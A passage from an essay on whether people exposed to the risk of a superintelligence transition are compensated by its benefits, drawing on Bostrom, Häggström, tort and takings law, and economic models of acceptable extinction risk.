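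Not all of the cures are clearly rescues. Bostrom considers a "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is unfortunate but living far beyond it makes nobody significantly better off. Someone who held that view would call curing a young mother's leukaemia a rescue, but might call extending her life to 300 a bonus. Bostrom rejects the view because he suspects that long life seems unappealing mainly because old age now brings illness, loneliness and the loss of friends, and he sees no reason why healthy years should stop being valuable at 70. That seems right, but something can be very valuable without being a rescue, as Unlucky's gold was. Counting the extra centuries as a rescue also requires the claim that death is as much a harm at 300 as at 30, which many people will accept and some won't.

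A rescuer also has to use no more force than the rescue needs. If there was a rope on the jetty and he broke the swimmer's arm because he didn't bother to fetch it, she has a good claim against him. Bostrom's models allow a similar complaint. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, since researchers could make rapid progress on safety once they had the actual system to study. Suppose developers skipped a six-month pause because a competitor was close behind. The cures would justify at most the risk that would have remained after the pause. Taking the rest of the risk brought the launch forward, which greatly benefited people who would otherwise have died in those six months but did rather little for anyone else.

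### One operation for the whole ward

The heart patient analogy in Bostrom's paper is the best-developed version of the idea that building superintelligence is a rescue. The patient has advanced coronary artery disease. Without an operation, he can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing chance of dying on any given day. Bypass surgery carries a much higher immediate risk of death, but if it succeeds, he gains many years in better health. Whether he should have it, and when, depends on his attitude to risk, how much he cares about later years, how much better he would feel, and whether a more skilful surgeon might become available.

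Bostrom offers the operation as a replacement for the Russian roulette analogy that other writers had used. The operation is the closer analogy because people would go on dying without superintelligence.

But the surgeon has to operate on the whole ward at once, and either everyone wakes up or nobody does. A woman of 85 with a failing heart wants the surgeon to start this afternoon, while a student with a sprained ankle, who expects to live another sixty years, would like the surgeon to get some practice first. Bostrom accepts that the best timing differs between people in this way, and writes that, other things equal, the old, sick and poor should prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure.

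If the operation succeeds, the student also benefits, since his own heart would have failed eventually. He can still object that the surgeon hurried, and exposed him to extra risk, for other people's sake. People who take a medical risk for someone else, as kidney donors do, normally get to decide whether to take it.

### Asking the patient

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a taxi that reaches a canal just as the bridge starts to lift. The driver asks the passenger and two members of his family whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. They say no. Häggström points out that the driver at least asked, while Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives his products might put at risk.

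In his reply to Bostrom's paper, Häggström complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". Bostrom could fairly answer that what is good for a patient is a separate question from who gets to choose, and he does write that his discussion does not by itself imply any particular policy. But that answer isn't enough for anyone who uses the surgery analogy to show that survivors have no claim, because the heart patient consented to the operation.

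When a patient arrives unconscious, the surgeon cannot ask him for consent, so she relies on what he would most likely have said. Philosophers call this *hypothetical consent*, the agreement a person would have given if asked. It substitutes for actual consent when actual consent is unavailable. If the patient is awake and able to answer, a surgeon who anesthetizes him without asking cannot excuse herself by proving that he would have said yes. Most of the people exposed to the risk from AI are like the second patient, because they can be asked.

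Häggström concedes that if everyone had to give informed consent, each person would have a veto and no large project could go ahead. Drawing on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, he adds that a procedure without a right to opt out should not be called informed consent. He asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In the later reply, he suggests the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

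A developer might argue that since asking everybody individually was impossible, humanity was in effect unconscious. That would excuse the developer for not getting each person's consent, but not for going ahead without any vote or without waiting for governments to hold one. The girl in Azerbaijan may have been too young to consent, but her parents were not, and nobody asked them either.

Hypothetical consent, meaning what people would have agreed to if asked, is also a rival explanation of Shiffrin's cases, because the drowning swimmer would obviously have agreed to a broken arm and Unlucky might not have. Shiffrin replies that the cases would still differ if both were equally likely to agree. She also suggests that consent is harder to guess for benefits, because which benefits a person wants is a more personal matter. This seems plausible for AI, since we can assume much more safely that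 nearly everyone would want a cure for Alzheimer's disease than that they would want a galaxy.

An honest question would ask about the cure and the danger together. Häggström guesses that if you asked an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, they would refuse even 1 per cent and think the offer crazy. A person with a terminal diagnosis might answer differently. Bostrom notes that what people say they want can differ from what is good for them, because they hold different beliefs about the danger, care about their grandchildren, or are mistaken about their own interests. But overruling people because they are confused about their true preferences is, as Häggström says, a kind of paternalism, and it no longer appeals to their consent.

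Asking survivors afterwards would not help either. Most would probably be glad that developers had gone ahead, but they would be just as glad whether the chance of extinction had been 1 per cent or 95 per cent, so their gladness is not evidence that the gamble was reasonable.

Even if we could prove that people would have agreed to the transition, we still wouldn't know on what terms. Suppose a film crew uses a woman's garden while she is on holiday, tidies up and leaves £200 on the kitchen table. She would have accepted £200, but she would also have asked for £2,000, and the crew would have paid it because no other garden had the right view of the sea. "She would have agreed" is true of both prices. Similarly, most people might have accepted the transition in return for cures and a good income, if the alternative was nothing. If they had been able to veto it, they might also have demanded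 a share of the resources in the Andromeda galaxy. The claim that people have already been compensated depends on the first bargain, and hypothetical consent gives no reason to prefer that bargain to the second.

### Two debts

A driver who dents a parked car and pays the garage in full, but never admits that he did it, has settled his debt for the loss but not for the wrong. To settle the second debt, he would have to acknowledge what he did, apologise, and show some willingness to accept the consequences. Conversely, someone can apologise well and never pay for the damage.

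Abundance and cures could settle the first debt to survivors, if they are owed one. Survivors benefit whether or not anyone calls the benefits payment, and most would consider themselves far better off. These benefits don't settle the second debt, because giving an income to everyone, including people born a century later, is not a way of acknowledging any wrong done to the people who were put at risk. If exposing them to the risk without asking was wrong, a developer who answered their complaint by pointing to their improved health would not be addressing it.

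A cosmic share might do somewhat better. It would go to the people who had run the risk, and those granting it could say publicly that this was the reason. In 1988, the US Congress similarly approved an apology and $20,000 for each surviving Japanese American whom the government had interned during the Second World War. The sum was clearly too small to make up for years of internment, but the payment mattered partly because it showed that the apology was serious.

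However, this argument supports an apology accompanied by something of value, which need not be a galaxy. The gift would have to be large enough not to seem insulting. If a few people owned millions of galaxies, $20,000 might well seem insulting, but a modest fortune would probably be enough. It also matters whose wealth is given away. If the galaxies belong to nobody, developers who hand them out give up only what they had hoped to take for themselves. The developers were also exposed to the risk, so giving everyone exposed an equal share would reward the people whose conduct was in question.

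Survivors who wanted someone held accountable for the wrong would have more use for a public inquiry into what the developers knew when they went ahead, with the power to remove the developers from control of the systems they had built. The inquiry could hold hearings before anyone had decided how to divide up the stars.

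## Which benefits the law deducts from compensation

Courts regularly deal with people who were harmed and also gained something. Suppose a swindler steals £10,000 from an investor and sends her £2,000 of it back as fake dividends. If a court then made him repay the full £10,000, she would end up with £12,000. Lawyers call this *double recovery*, because she would recover £2,000 of her loss twice.

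Deductions are harder to justify when the gain is of a different kind from the loss, or when it came from someone other than the person who caused the loss. The law professors Porat and Posner (2014) write in *Offsetting Benefits* that the rules for such cases are "widely acknowledged to be a mess". Opponents of the risk-bearing claim want a deduction of this kind when they argue that survivors have already been compensated. Courts deduct benefits only from a proven loss, and the asbestos cases suggest that survivors would have trouble proving one. If a court did accept that exposure to a risk of extinction was a loss, it would still have to decide which benefits the developers could deduct.

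### Apples and pears

The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* summarizes American law on civil wrongs, and courts often follow it. It is published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 920, a court deducts a benefit from compensation only if the harmful act also benefited the same interest of the victim that it harmed, and only as far as the deduction is equitable.

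In one of the Restatement illustrations that Porat and Posner collect, a surgeon operates on someone's eye without consent and destroys its sight. The surgeon can reduce the damages by showing that the operation saved the patient from going blind in the other eye. In another, someone falsely accuses a soft-drink seller of murder, and cannot reduce the damages by showing that the scandal increased the seller's sales, because reputation and sales are different interests.

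Courts have decided real cases the same way. One woman took a drug that makes bone fractures less likely, and it damaged her jaw and teeth. When she sued the manufacturer for failing to warn her properly, a federal court in Florida allowed a deduction for the good the drug had done her. But in *Read v. Webster* (1921), a trespasser flooded a man's land in Vermont, and the owner cut ice from the floodwater and sold it. The court refused to deduct the owner's profits from his compensation. Courts usually explain such refusals by saying that a wrongdoer should not be able to force a benefit on someone and then pay less because of it. This reason does not fit the rule perfectly, since the surgeon also forced a benefit on his patient.

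Longer life is the easiest of the survivors' gains to deduct under section 920, because the transition endangered their lives and then lengthened them, harming and helping the same interest. Cures for fatal diseases also count. It is less clear whether a cure for eczema counts, because it improves health without improving the chance of survival. That depends on whether the interest is survival or bodily health in general, and Porat and Posner complain that courts never explain how to define an interest.

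Wealth is a different interest from life, so section 920 would not normally let developers deduct the value of abundance from compensation for endangering people's lives. In a Pennsylvania case from 1953, a telephone installer who could no longer do his job after a road accident moved to a desk job with higher pay. The court refused to deduct the raise from the damages the driver owed him. The Restatement does allow a deduction when both the loss and the gain are financial. For example, a couple who sold their house to pay for a bunker could not claim the price of the house if the transition later made them millionaires.

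Abundance may also come with losses that are not compensated. Porat and Posner imagine a forest ranger who loves the outdoors and has to take a better-paid office job after an injury. They argue that if a court will not compensate him for the lost pleasure, it should not deduct the extra pay either. A survivor who lost her profession to machines could make the same argument about her new income and free time.

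Courts do not always follow the rule about separate interests, as wrongful-birth cases show. In these cases, parents sue medical professionals whose negligence led to the birth of a child they had tried to avoid having, often one with a serious disability. According to *The Right Recovery for Wrongful Birth* (2019), most American courts that have faced such claims now allow them but disagree about nearly everything else. A court applying section 920 should not deduct the parents' joy in having the child from their compensation for the cost of raising the child, because joy and money are different interests.

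Porat and Posner find that most courts do so anyway. In *University of Arizona Health Sciences Center v. Superior Court* (1983), Arizona's highest court sided with courts that let parents claim the full cost of raising a child but deduct the benefits. These courts have usually reasoned that the emotional and financial effects of having a child are too closely connected to separate. If that is a good enough reason, developers could try arguing that wealth and health are also too closely connected to separate, since money buys medical care.

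English judges have tried to offset like against like. Auckland and Goold's *Offsetting Damages in Wrongful Conception and Birth Cases* quotes Lord Toulson, who said courts could offset apples against apples and pears against pears, "but not apples against pears". Even a benefit and a harm of the same kind can be difficult to compare. In *Ryan Bennett Lodato, et al. v. Kenneth Kappy, M.D.* (2002), a New Jersey trial judge told jurors to deduct the parents' joy in their son from the damages for their distress. Both are emotions, but the parents appealed, and it is not obvious that joy in a child makes up for distress at having lost the choice. Similarly, a survivor's relief that cancer is curable might not make up for ten years of fearing AI.

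Wasserman (2021), in *The Moral Cost of Compensatory Damage Claims in Reproductive Negligence Cases*, notes that unsympathetic courts see these parents as inconsistent for seeking damages over a mistake they would no longer undo, because it gave them a child they love. Most survivors would be in the same position. Wasserman's own concern is that suing over the child's birth conflicts with accepting the child unconditionally. Survivors would not have this problem, because they can love their long lives and resent the gamble without being unfair to anyone.

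### Payments from someone else

American courts usually refuse to deduct from damages any help the victim gets from somebody other than the wrongdoer. This is the *collateral source rule*, which section 920A of the Restatement sets out. In a 1904 case against a railway, Georgia's Supreme Court held that a wrongdoer gets no credit when the victim's employer keeps paying his wages as a favour. In *Redpath v. Belfast and County Down Railway* (1947), a court in Northern Ireland likewise refused to deduct what victims of a train accident received from a local charity fund.

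The usual reason is that donors want to help the victims, not the railway. If courts deducted donations, Porat and Posner add, many people would stop giving, since their money would only reduce what the railway had to pay. In one exception, New York's highest court refused in 1962 to let an injured doctor claim the cost of treatment that his colleagues had given him free.

The collateral source rule therefore allows some victims to collect twice for the same loss. Courts accept this because they would rather overcompensate the victim than let the wrongdoer pay too little. This weakens the last premise of the already-compensated reply, that paying again for the same loss counts it twice. Even if a second payment does count the loss twice, a court may still order it when the first came from someone other than the wrongdoer.

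How the rule applies to survivors depends on who provides the benefits. If an AI company cured a man's cancer in its own clinic, it could ask to deduct the value of the cure from his compensation. If a public health service cured him with a drug the company had designed, the company's case would be weaker, even though he would be just as healthy. The same goes for treatments that add centuries to his life. A basic income that governments paid from taxes would be a collateral benefit, while AI firms' payments under the Windfall Clause would come from the firms themselves.

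Porat and Posner think courts should ask instead whether a benefit is new or has only changed hands. In one case they discuss, donors gave $20 million to rebuild a synagogue destroyed by a negligent fire. The money only moved from the donors to the congregation, so it did not reduce society's loss from the fire. A cure for Alzheimer's disease would be a new benefit, because patients gain from it without others losing as much. On this approach, developers could deduct the value of the cure no matter who delivered it. They could also deduct wealth that the machines had created, but not wealth that a government had only moved from one person to another.

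Porat and Posner add that the wrongful act must have made the benefit more likely. Someone who makes a traveller miss a plane that then crashes, as the airline did in Woodward's case, deserves no credit for the escape, because missing a flight is as likely to put people on a doomed plane as to keep them off one. Building advanced AI passes this test because it makes cures far more likely. Cutting corners on safety may fail it, because doing so might bring the cures forward by a year but make it less likely that anyone lives to receive them. If developers wronged the survivors by being careless, they should not get credit for cures that careful work was more likely to produce.

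However, the main reason for tolerating double recovery is weaker if the cosmic share would come from unowned space. Denying a survivor a galaxy would save the developers nothing, unless the developers would keep it instead.

### Gains from the same event

Lawyers in much of continental Europe start from a broader principle, *compensatio lucri cum damno*, the setting off of gain against loss. If one event causes both, the court subtracts the gain from the compensation, even when someone other than the wrongdoer provided it. The main exception is for benefits whose purpose would make the subtraction inappropriate.

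Italy's Court of Cassation applied the principle in several judgments in May 2018. In one, medical negligence had left a newborn needing care for life. The child was entitled to a state allowance for severely disabled people who need constant help. The court deducted the allowance from the damages for future care, since both would pay for the same thing. In another, it refused to deduct a surviving spouse's state pension from damages for the death, partly because the dead spouse had earned the pension through contributions.

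Under this principle, the difference between wealth and life as interests would matter little. The event that endangered survivors also produced the cures, the longer lives and the abundance, so developers could ask a court to subtract all three. The court would then consider what each benefit was for. Life-extending treatment and cures for fatal diseases would be good candidates for deduction because they serve the same purpose as compensation for a reduced chance of living.

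A general income is harder to deduct. The Italian child received the allowance because of the disability the negligence had caused, whereas everyone would receive the income, whether or not they had been in danger. Bostrom and colleagues' distinction between compensation for the risk and cheap generosity would then matter in court. A government that wanted its payments to settle the survivors' claims should say so when it made them, and explain why people who had faced no risk were getting the same amount.

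### Special and general benefits

When a government takes part of someone's land to build a road, the road may make the rest of the land more valuable. In the US Supreme Court's *Bauman v. Ross* (1897), landowners challenged an act of Congress that extended Washington's street plan into the rest of the District of Columbia. The act required juries to reduce an owner's compensation if the new road raised the value of his remaining land. The owners argued that this violated the Constitution's promise of "just compensation."

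The Court upheld the act, reasoning that an owner should receive the value of what he has lost "and no more", since paying him extra would be unjust to the public. If a city widens a street by taking the front of a plot, the land behind becomes the new front and rises in price. The owner should not collect the full value of the old front and also keep the gain on the new one.

The Court approved deductions for *special benefits*, which go directly to the owner's remaining land. Many state courts refused to deduct *general benefits*, which everyone in the district shares, such as the higher prices that follow when a railway attracts new residents. A New Jersey court thought such gains were too uncertain to calculate when the government took the land. In Kansas, Justice David Brewer reasoned that an owner already pays for his share of these benefits through taxes.

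The states never agreed on a single rule. In 1897 New York deducted both kinds of benefit and Mississippi deducted neither. A few states deducted benefits from the damages for harm to the remaining land, but not from the price of the land taken. In *Campbell v. Road Commissioners* (1917), the North Carolina Supreme Court accepted that legislators could choose to have every kind of benefit deducted.

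The California Supreme Court abandoned the distinction in *Los Angeles County Metropolitan Transportation Authority v. Continental Development Corp.* (1997). The authority had taken a narrow strip of a company's land for an elevated railway, and a jury awarded the company about $1 million for damage to the rest. Because many other properties would also gain from a new station within a ten-minute walk, the trial judge had excluded evidence that it might add some $4 million to the value of the company's property. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial on the damages. Justice Kennard, dissenting in part, objected that most other states still followed the old rule.

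The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Borough of Harvey Cedars v. Harvey Karan and Phyllis Karan* (2013) is closer to the survivors' case, because the benefit was protection from disaster. The borough took more than a quarter of the Karans' beachfront land to build part of a 22-foot dune that would shield the whole island from storms. It offered them $300. The dune blocked their view of the sea, and a jury awarded them $375,000. But an engineer had testified that the house had a 56 per cent chance of being completely destroyed within 30 years without the dune, and would probably survive 200 years or more with it. The trial judge kept this from the jury because the dune protected everyone. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial, reasoning that anyone buying the house would care whether the sea was likely to destroy it.

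Cures, longer life and abundance would all be general benefits under the older rule, because they would go to everyone. The Karans gained more from the dune than people further inland, but the trial judge held that a general benefit does not become special because some people enjoy more of it. By that reasoning, the three benefits would still be general even if an 85-year-old with a failing heart gained more from them than a healthy student. Under the newer approach, courts could deduct all three from compensation if someone could calculate their value.

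Both approaches exclude speculative benefits, which a taker could otherwise use to avoid paying compensation. In nineteenth-century California, railway companies often took part of a person's land and paid nothing, claiming that the railway would make the rest more valuable. AI developers would be making a similar claim if they told people before launch that future cures would compensate them for the risk. Courts in land cases value benefits as of the date of the taking, and the nearest equivalent for survivors is the date when developers exposed them to the danger. The cures would have been speculative on that date, even if a successful transition later made them real.

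### The brother born afterwards

Suppose the girl in Azerbaijan has a brother, born five years after the transition has gone well. He gets the same benefits as she does without having been in danger, just as the gambler's other neighbours each got £5,000 although he never touched their cars. That makes it hard to call her benefits payment for the risk.

This is the strongest objection to the reply that people are already compensated, and landowners have made a version of it since the nineteenth century. In an 1852 case that the New Jersey Supreme Court quotes, judges saw no reason why a man whose land lies under a road should contribute more to it than a neighbour who benefits equally. Suppose a road adds £2,000 to the value of each of two farms but takes a £2,000 strip from one of them. If the government deducts the benefit from compensation, the farmer who lost the strip receives no payment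 and ends up where he started, while his neighbour is £2,000 richer. In the California case, Justice Baxter similarly objected to deducting benefits that owners who had lost no land would share.

The usual answer is that McMahan and most other people measure compensation against a person's own baseline, not against how their neighbours fare. By this test, the farmer has been compensated because he is as well off as he was before the road. The girl has been compensated too if she is far better off than she would have been without the transition, however lucky her brother is.

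This answer works only if she would not have received the benefits anyway. If a factory gives every worker a £1,000 Christmas bonus, including one whose hand was crushed by a faulty machine, the bonus does not compensate her for the injury, because she would have received it without being injured. The girl's case is different if the alternative was no advanced AI at all, because neither she nor her brother would then have had the cures. But if the alternative was a safer transition that would have produced the same cures a little later, she would probably have had most of the benefits without facing so much danger, and developers cannot count those benefits as compensation for the extra risk.

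Her brother enjoys the benefits without having run the risk, but those benefits might have been impossible if nobody had run it, so his good fortune does not settle which alternative is the right one.

Even if the girl has no uncompensated loss, she can still complain that the burden was unfairly shared. She and her brother both benefit from the transition, but only she risked her life for it. Her complaint is like the farmer's complaint that he alone gave up land for the road. It does not depend on the developers having done anything wrong.

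Congress partly dealt with this problem in the act that the Court upheld in *Bauman*. Half the compensation for each road came from the owners of land that the road had made more valuable, in proportion to their gains. Because the neighbours had to help pay, owners who had lost land did not need to receive more than they had lost.

People born after the transition could similarly help pay for the risk. Suppose the exposure cost the girl the equivalent of $100,000, and nine people are born later for every survivor. If all ten shared the cost equally, the other nine would each pay her $10,000, and she would bear the remaining $10,000 herself. This would not be double recovery, because the payments would spread the cost, not compensate her twice for the same loss. But she could not receive more than the exposure had cost her, so she would have a claim to a galaxy only if it was worth no more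 than that to her.

Such payments should also vary with the risk each person ran. Someone born a week before the danger ended would have a much smaller claim than someone who had lived through all of it. The brother could object that he never asked for these benefits and could not have refused to be born into a world that had them. Funding the payments from unowned resources in space would avoid billing him, but it would leave less for him and for everyone born later.

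People do not usually think they owe money to earlier generations whose risks improved their lives, such as the first open-heart surgery patients. But most of those patients are dead, and many chose the operation, whereas the girl had no choice and might live next door to her brother for a thousand years.

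## How large the benefits are against the risk, and for whom

The girl's $100,000 in the last example was an invented figure. We need a common unit to judge whether abundance, cures and longer lives would compensate her for being exposed to the risk. Years of life and money are two such units, and they give very different answers.

### Forty years against 1,400

The rise from 40 remaining years to about 1,400 comes from Bostrom's simplest model, in which the only options are to launch superintelligence immediately or never. The 40 is a rounded figure, based on a life expectancy of roughly 73 and a median age of a little over 30. To get 1,400, Bostrom assumes that medicine would hold everybody's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07 per cent, which is typical of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years or so on average, because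 1 divided by 0.0007 is about 1,400.

If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, a person's life expectancy after launching is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years as long as *x* is below about 97 per cent, since a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years averages out at 42 years.

Bostrom considers the 1,400 years conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent many accidents and infections. But the figure assumes a treatment that keeps an old person's risk of death at the level of a 20-year-old's, which no treatment has yet done. Bostrom also considers a case where ageing remains unsolved and remaining life expectancy rises only from 40 years to 60. The break-even risk then falls to 33 per cent, or to 67 per cent if those 60 years would be twice as good as life is now.

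In these sums, a person's thousandth extra year is worth as much as her first. Bostrom doubts that most people value years this way, because few would toss a coin that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails. In his later models, he therefore values each extra year less than the one before, at a rate he takes from health economics. Applied to the simple model, that rate lowers the break-even risk only from 97 per cent to about 93. The rate may be too low, since it implies that people would accept a 40 per cent chance of death to double the life they have left.

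Häggström guesses that the average person would refuse even a 1 per cent risk for a life of 1,000 years, which implies a far steeper rate. If people refused only because of how they valued the years, the extra 960 years would be worth less to them than about five months, a hundredth of the 40 years they already expect. It is hard to believe that people would value healthy years among friends so little. More plausibly, they would refuse because they doubted that anyone could deliver the 1,000 years, or because the same catastrophe would kill their children.

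Survivors can also look well compensated for a gamble that was not worth taking. Suppose people would live another 40 years without the transition and 60 after it, but the transition carried a 40 per cent risk of death. Each survivor gained 20 years, which is more than the 16 years (40 per cent of 40) that each person could expect to lose to the risk. Yet people who took the gamble would live 36 more years on average, rather than 40, so a person who cared only about years would have turned it down. The next section is about whether the survivor's own gain is the right thing to count, a choice that makes little difference when the risk is small.

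### What readers made of the 97 per cent

Some readers took Bostrom to mean that a 97 per cent risk of extinction would be acceptable. One of them pointed to a footnote in which he says the risk can be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 97 people in every 100 and give the other three 1,400 years each would be as good as a launch with a 97 per cent chance of killing everybody. Most people would find the first launch monstrous, and the second looks even worse because it would probably leave nobody to have children or remember the dead.

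Bostrom answered that he had not called any such risk acceptable. The simple model shows only that, under its assumptions, launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk is below that level. His later models add some of what it leaves out. He also suggested that killing a random part of humanity might be wrong in a way that letting technology progress is not, even if the expected results were the same. In a preface to the online version, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

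That deals with the charge, but it does not reassure Häggström. He reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing ahead, which he finds abhorrent. He had already worried that politicians might take an older argument of Bostrom's literally as a guide to policy, and he thinks the worry applies more strongly now.

The model counts only a person's own years of life, so using it to argue that survivors are already compensated requires more than Bostrom claims for it. A mother exposed to the risk also stood to lose her children. The cures would save the children too, so caring about one's family increases both the benefit and the harm to be weighed. Caring whether humanity continues mainly increases the harm, unless superintelligence would also protect humanity from other dangers, as Bostrom hopes. The model also treats death as the worst outcome, although people might reasonably fear it less than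 being kept alive under somebody's permanent control.

### The price of a 1 per cent risk

Governments routinely put a price on small risks of death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, and economists call that sum the *value of a statistical life*. (The next section covers the philosopher John Broome's objection to pricing deaths this way.)

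*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) applies the method to extinction. US agencies value a life at around $10 million or more. At $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than the country produces per person in a year (about $85,000).

By the same rule, $1 million would compensate someone for a 10 per cent risk of death, and $10 million would compensate them for certain death. But hardly anyone would agree to die for $10 million, so the rule must fail at some point as the risk rises.

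For people who are paying to avoid a risk, it gives too high a figure. Jones considers a 1 per cent risk of extinction, half of which money could remove. A shortcut that values every dollar as people value it now suggests spending 40 per cent of GDP on safety each year for ten years. When he solves the problem properly, the answer is 15.8 per cent. People who have already given up a good part of their income have to give up things they care about more, and the later spending also removes less risk. (If they care about one future generation as large as the present population, the answer rises to 29.5 per cent.)

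But survivors would be asking what makes up for a risk, and for them the rule gives too low a figure, because each extra dollar is worth less to someone who has already received many. An earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), has numbers that show how much this matters. Jones values a year of life for the average American at about six times that person's annual consumption, which he puts at around $40,000. In one version of his model, each doubling of consumption adds half as much wellbeing as the doubling before it. A person's wellbeing in a year is then 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's average. This equals 6 at today's average and stays below 7 however much consumption grows.

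Higher consumption for life makes up for a one-off risk of death *p* when (1 − *p*) × (7 − 1/*c*) equals 6, where *c* is the new consumption as a multiple of the old. A 1 per cent risk requires a rise of about 6 per cent, much as the simple rule suggests. A 5 per cent risk requires a rise of 46 per cent, compared with 30 per cent under the simple rule. For a 10 per cent risk, consumption has to triple to $120,000 a year, whereas the simple rule gives a rise of only 60 per cent. Once the risk reaches one in seven, no income is high enough, because a six-in-seven chance of living with unlimited consumption is worth no more than the life the person already had.

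Bostrom and colleagues imagined an income of $40,000 a year for every human. For the average American, adding this to current consumption would make up for a risk of just under 8 per cent. If everyone's wellbeing depends on money in the same way, the income would make up for a larger risk for poorer people, about 21 per cent for someone who lives on $20,000 a year compared with 2.5 per cent for someone who lives on $80,000.

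The same arithmetic makes it easy to underpay the poor. The value of a statistical life for the person on $20,000 is about $2 million, a fifth of the average American's, because she has less to spend on her own safety. Anyone who priced the Azerbaijani girl's exposure to the risk at what her family would pay to avoid it might conclude that a few thousand dollars was enough compensation.

### What wealth is worth without longer life

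Jones's earlier paper also directly compares wealth with longer life. In his model without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption grows by 10 per cent a year, but there is a one-time risk at the start that everyone dies. Jones calculates the highest risk that a planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing would accept, first with the death rate unchanged and then with AI halving it, which raises life expectancy to 200 years.

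| What each doubling of consumption adds | Highest acceptable risk, faster growth only | Highest acceptable risk, faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About as much as the last one | 35.0% | 57.2% |
| Half as much as the last one | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| A quarter as much as the last one | 1.9% | 26.5% |

In the second and third rows, extraordinary growth justifies very little risk. Ordinary growth of 2 per cent would eventually make people rich anyway, and once they are rich, more money does little for them. Even making consumption infinite on the first day would raise the acceptable risk only from 4.9 to 7.1 per cent, and from 1.9 to 2.6 per cent. Halving the death rate raises it far more because, as Jones puts it, mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", and people who may have little use for more money can still benefit from living longer.

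Jones's 29 per cent is much lower than Bostrom's 97 per cent mainly because Jones assumes a much smaller medical gain. He assumes that lifespan doubles, while Bostrom assumes that people's remaining years are multiplied by 35. Jones also gives later years less weight than earlier ones. If he counted all years equally and ignored growth, doubling lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50 per cent. Like Bostrom, he treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10 per cent of the population. He notes that many people feel these are different, which could lower all his figures.

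Whether these results show that survivors are already compensated depends on how large the risk was. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. If the risk was 10 per cent and extra money loses its value as quickly as in the lower two rows, abundance alone would not have been worth the risk, but abundance together with a halved death rate would have been, by a wide margin. The argument against the risk-bearing claim therefore depends much more on better medicine than on abundance, though opponents of the claim often mention abundance first.

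### No AI, or slower AI

The comparison so far has been with a world that never builds advanced AI. Even in that world, ordinary medicine may improve and lengthen people's lives. If it gave them another 200 years of life, the break-even risk in Bostrom's simple model would fall from 97 per cent to 86 per cent.

A slower transition makes a much bigger difference. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that would take 18 months at full speed to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. He uses judgments from the AI Futures Project to put the risk of catastrophe (an irreversible loss of human control) along the way at 75 per cent.

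In his alternative, the company puts all its computing power into safety research for some months, then follows the original development path at the original pace. Its stock of computing power keeps growing during the wait. A company that starts a year late, with four times as much computing power, needs an eighth of it to repeat the path instead of half, and can use some of the rest for more safety research. Every stage arrives at most a year late. In Gan's scenario, the risk of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have got from AI services over five years.

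Those numbers depend on how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, which, as Gan stresses, nobody has measured. If the research is much less productive than he assumes, a year would not be enough. But if he is roughly right, and we count a catastrophe as everyone's death, then in Bostrom's terms each person has a 25 per cent chance of 1,400 years of life at full speed, or 350 years on average. With a year's wait, the average person in his model could expect about 1,255 years. Even an 85-year-old with a one-in-ten chance of dying during the extra year could expect about 1,165.

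A survivor of the full-speed transition would have gained over a thousand years of life compared with a world without AI. But she would have got the same cures at most a year later in the slower transition, without the additional 67 per cent risk. The cures could therefore compensate her only for the first 8 per cent of risk, which she would have run in the slower transition too.

A developer might reply that a slower transition was never available, because if it had waited, a competitor would have launched at full speed. This may well be true of each company on its own, but the companies and their governments together might still have had a slower option, and the survivor's complaint could be against all of them. Whether a slower transition was possible depends partly on facts about safety research and what rivals would have agreed to. Estimates of life expectancy can't settle which of the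 possible alternatives people were entitled to, because that is a moral question.

### The student and the 85-year-old

A slower transition would not be better for everyone if the wait were longer and the gain in safety smaller. Suppose developers can launch now with a 10 per cent risk of killing everyone, or in ten years with a 5 per cent risk, and that survivors of a launch can expect 1,400 years of life either way. Launching now gives everybody an expected 1,260 years, which is 90 per cent of 1,400. Waiting gives a person the years they can expect to live before the launch, plus 95 per cent of 1,400 years multiplied by their chance of still being alive at the launch. This calculation follows a formula in an appendix to Bostrom's paper.

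| Person | Yearly risk of death before launch | Expected years, launch now | Expected years, launch in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy 20-year-old | 0.07% | 1,260 | about 1,330 |
| Average person in the model | 2.5% (1 in 40) | 1,260 | about 1,045 |
| Frail 85-year-old | 10% | 1,260 | about 495 |

The 20-year-old will almost certainly live to see the later launch, so launching early doubles her risk for very little benefit and reduces her life expectancy by about 70 years. The 85-year-old will probably be dead in ten years, so waiting reduces his by about 765 years. An early launch is better for people whose yearly risk of death is above about 0.6 per cent, a level that people in rich countries typically reach in their fifties. Age matters here only because it affects the chance of dying soon, so a 20-year-old with an untreatable cancer has the same interest in an early launch as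 the 85-year-old.

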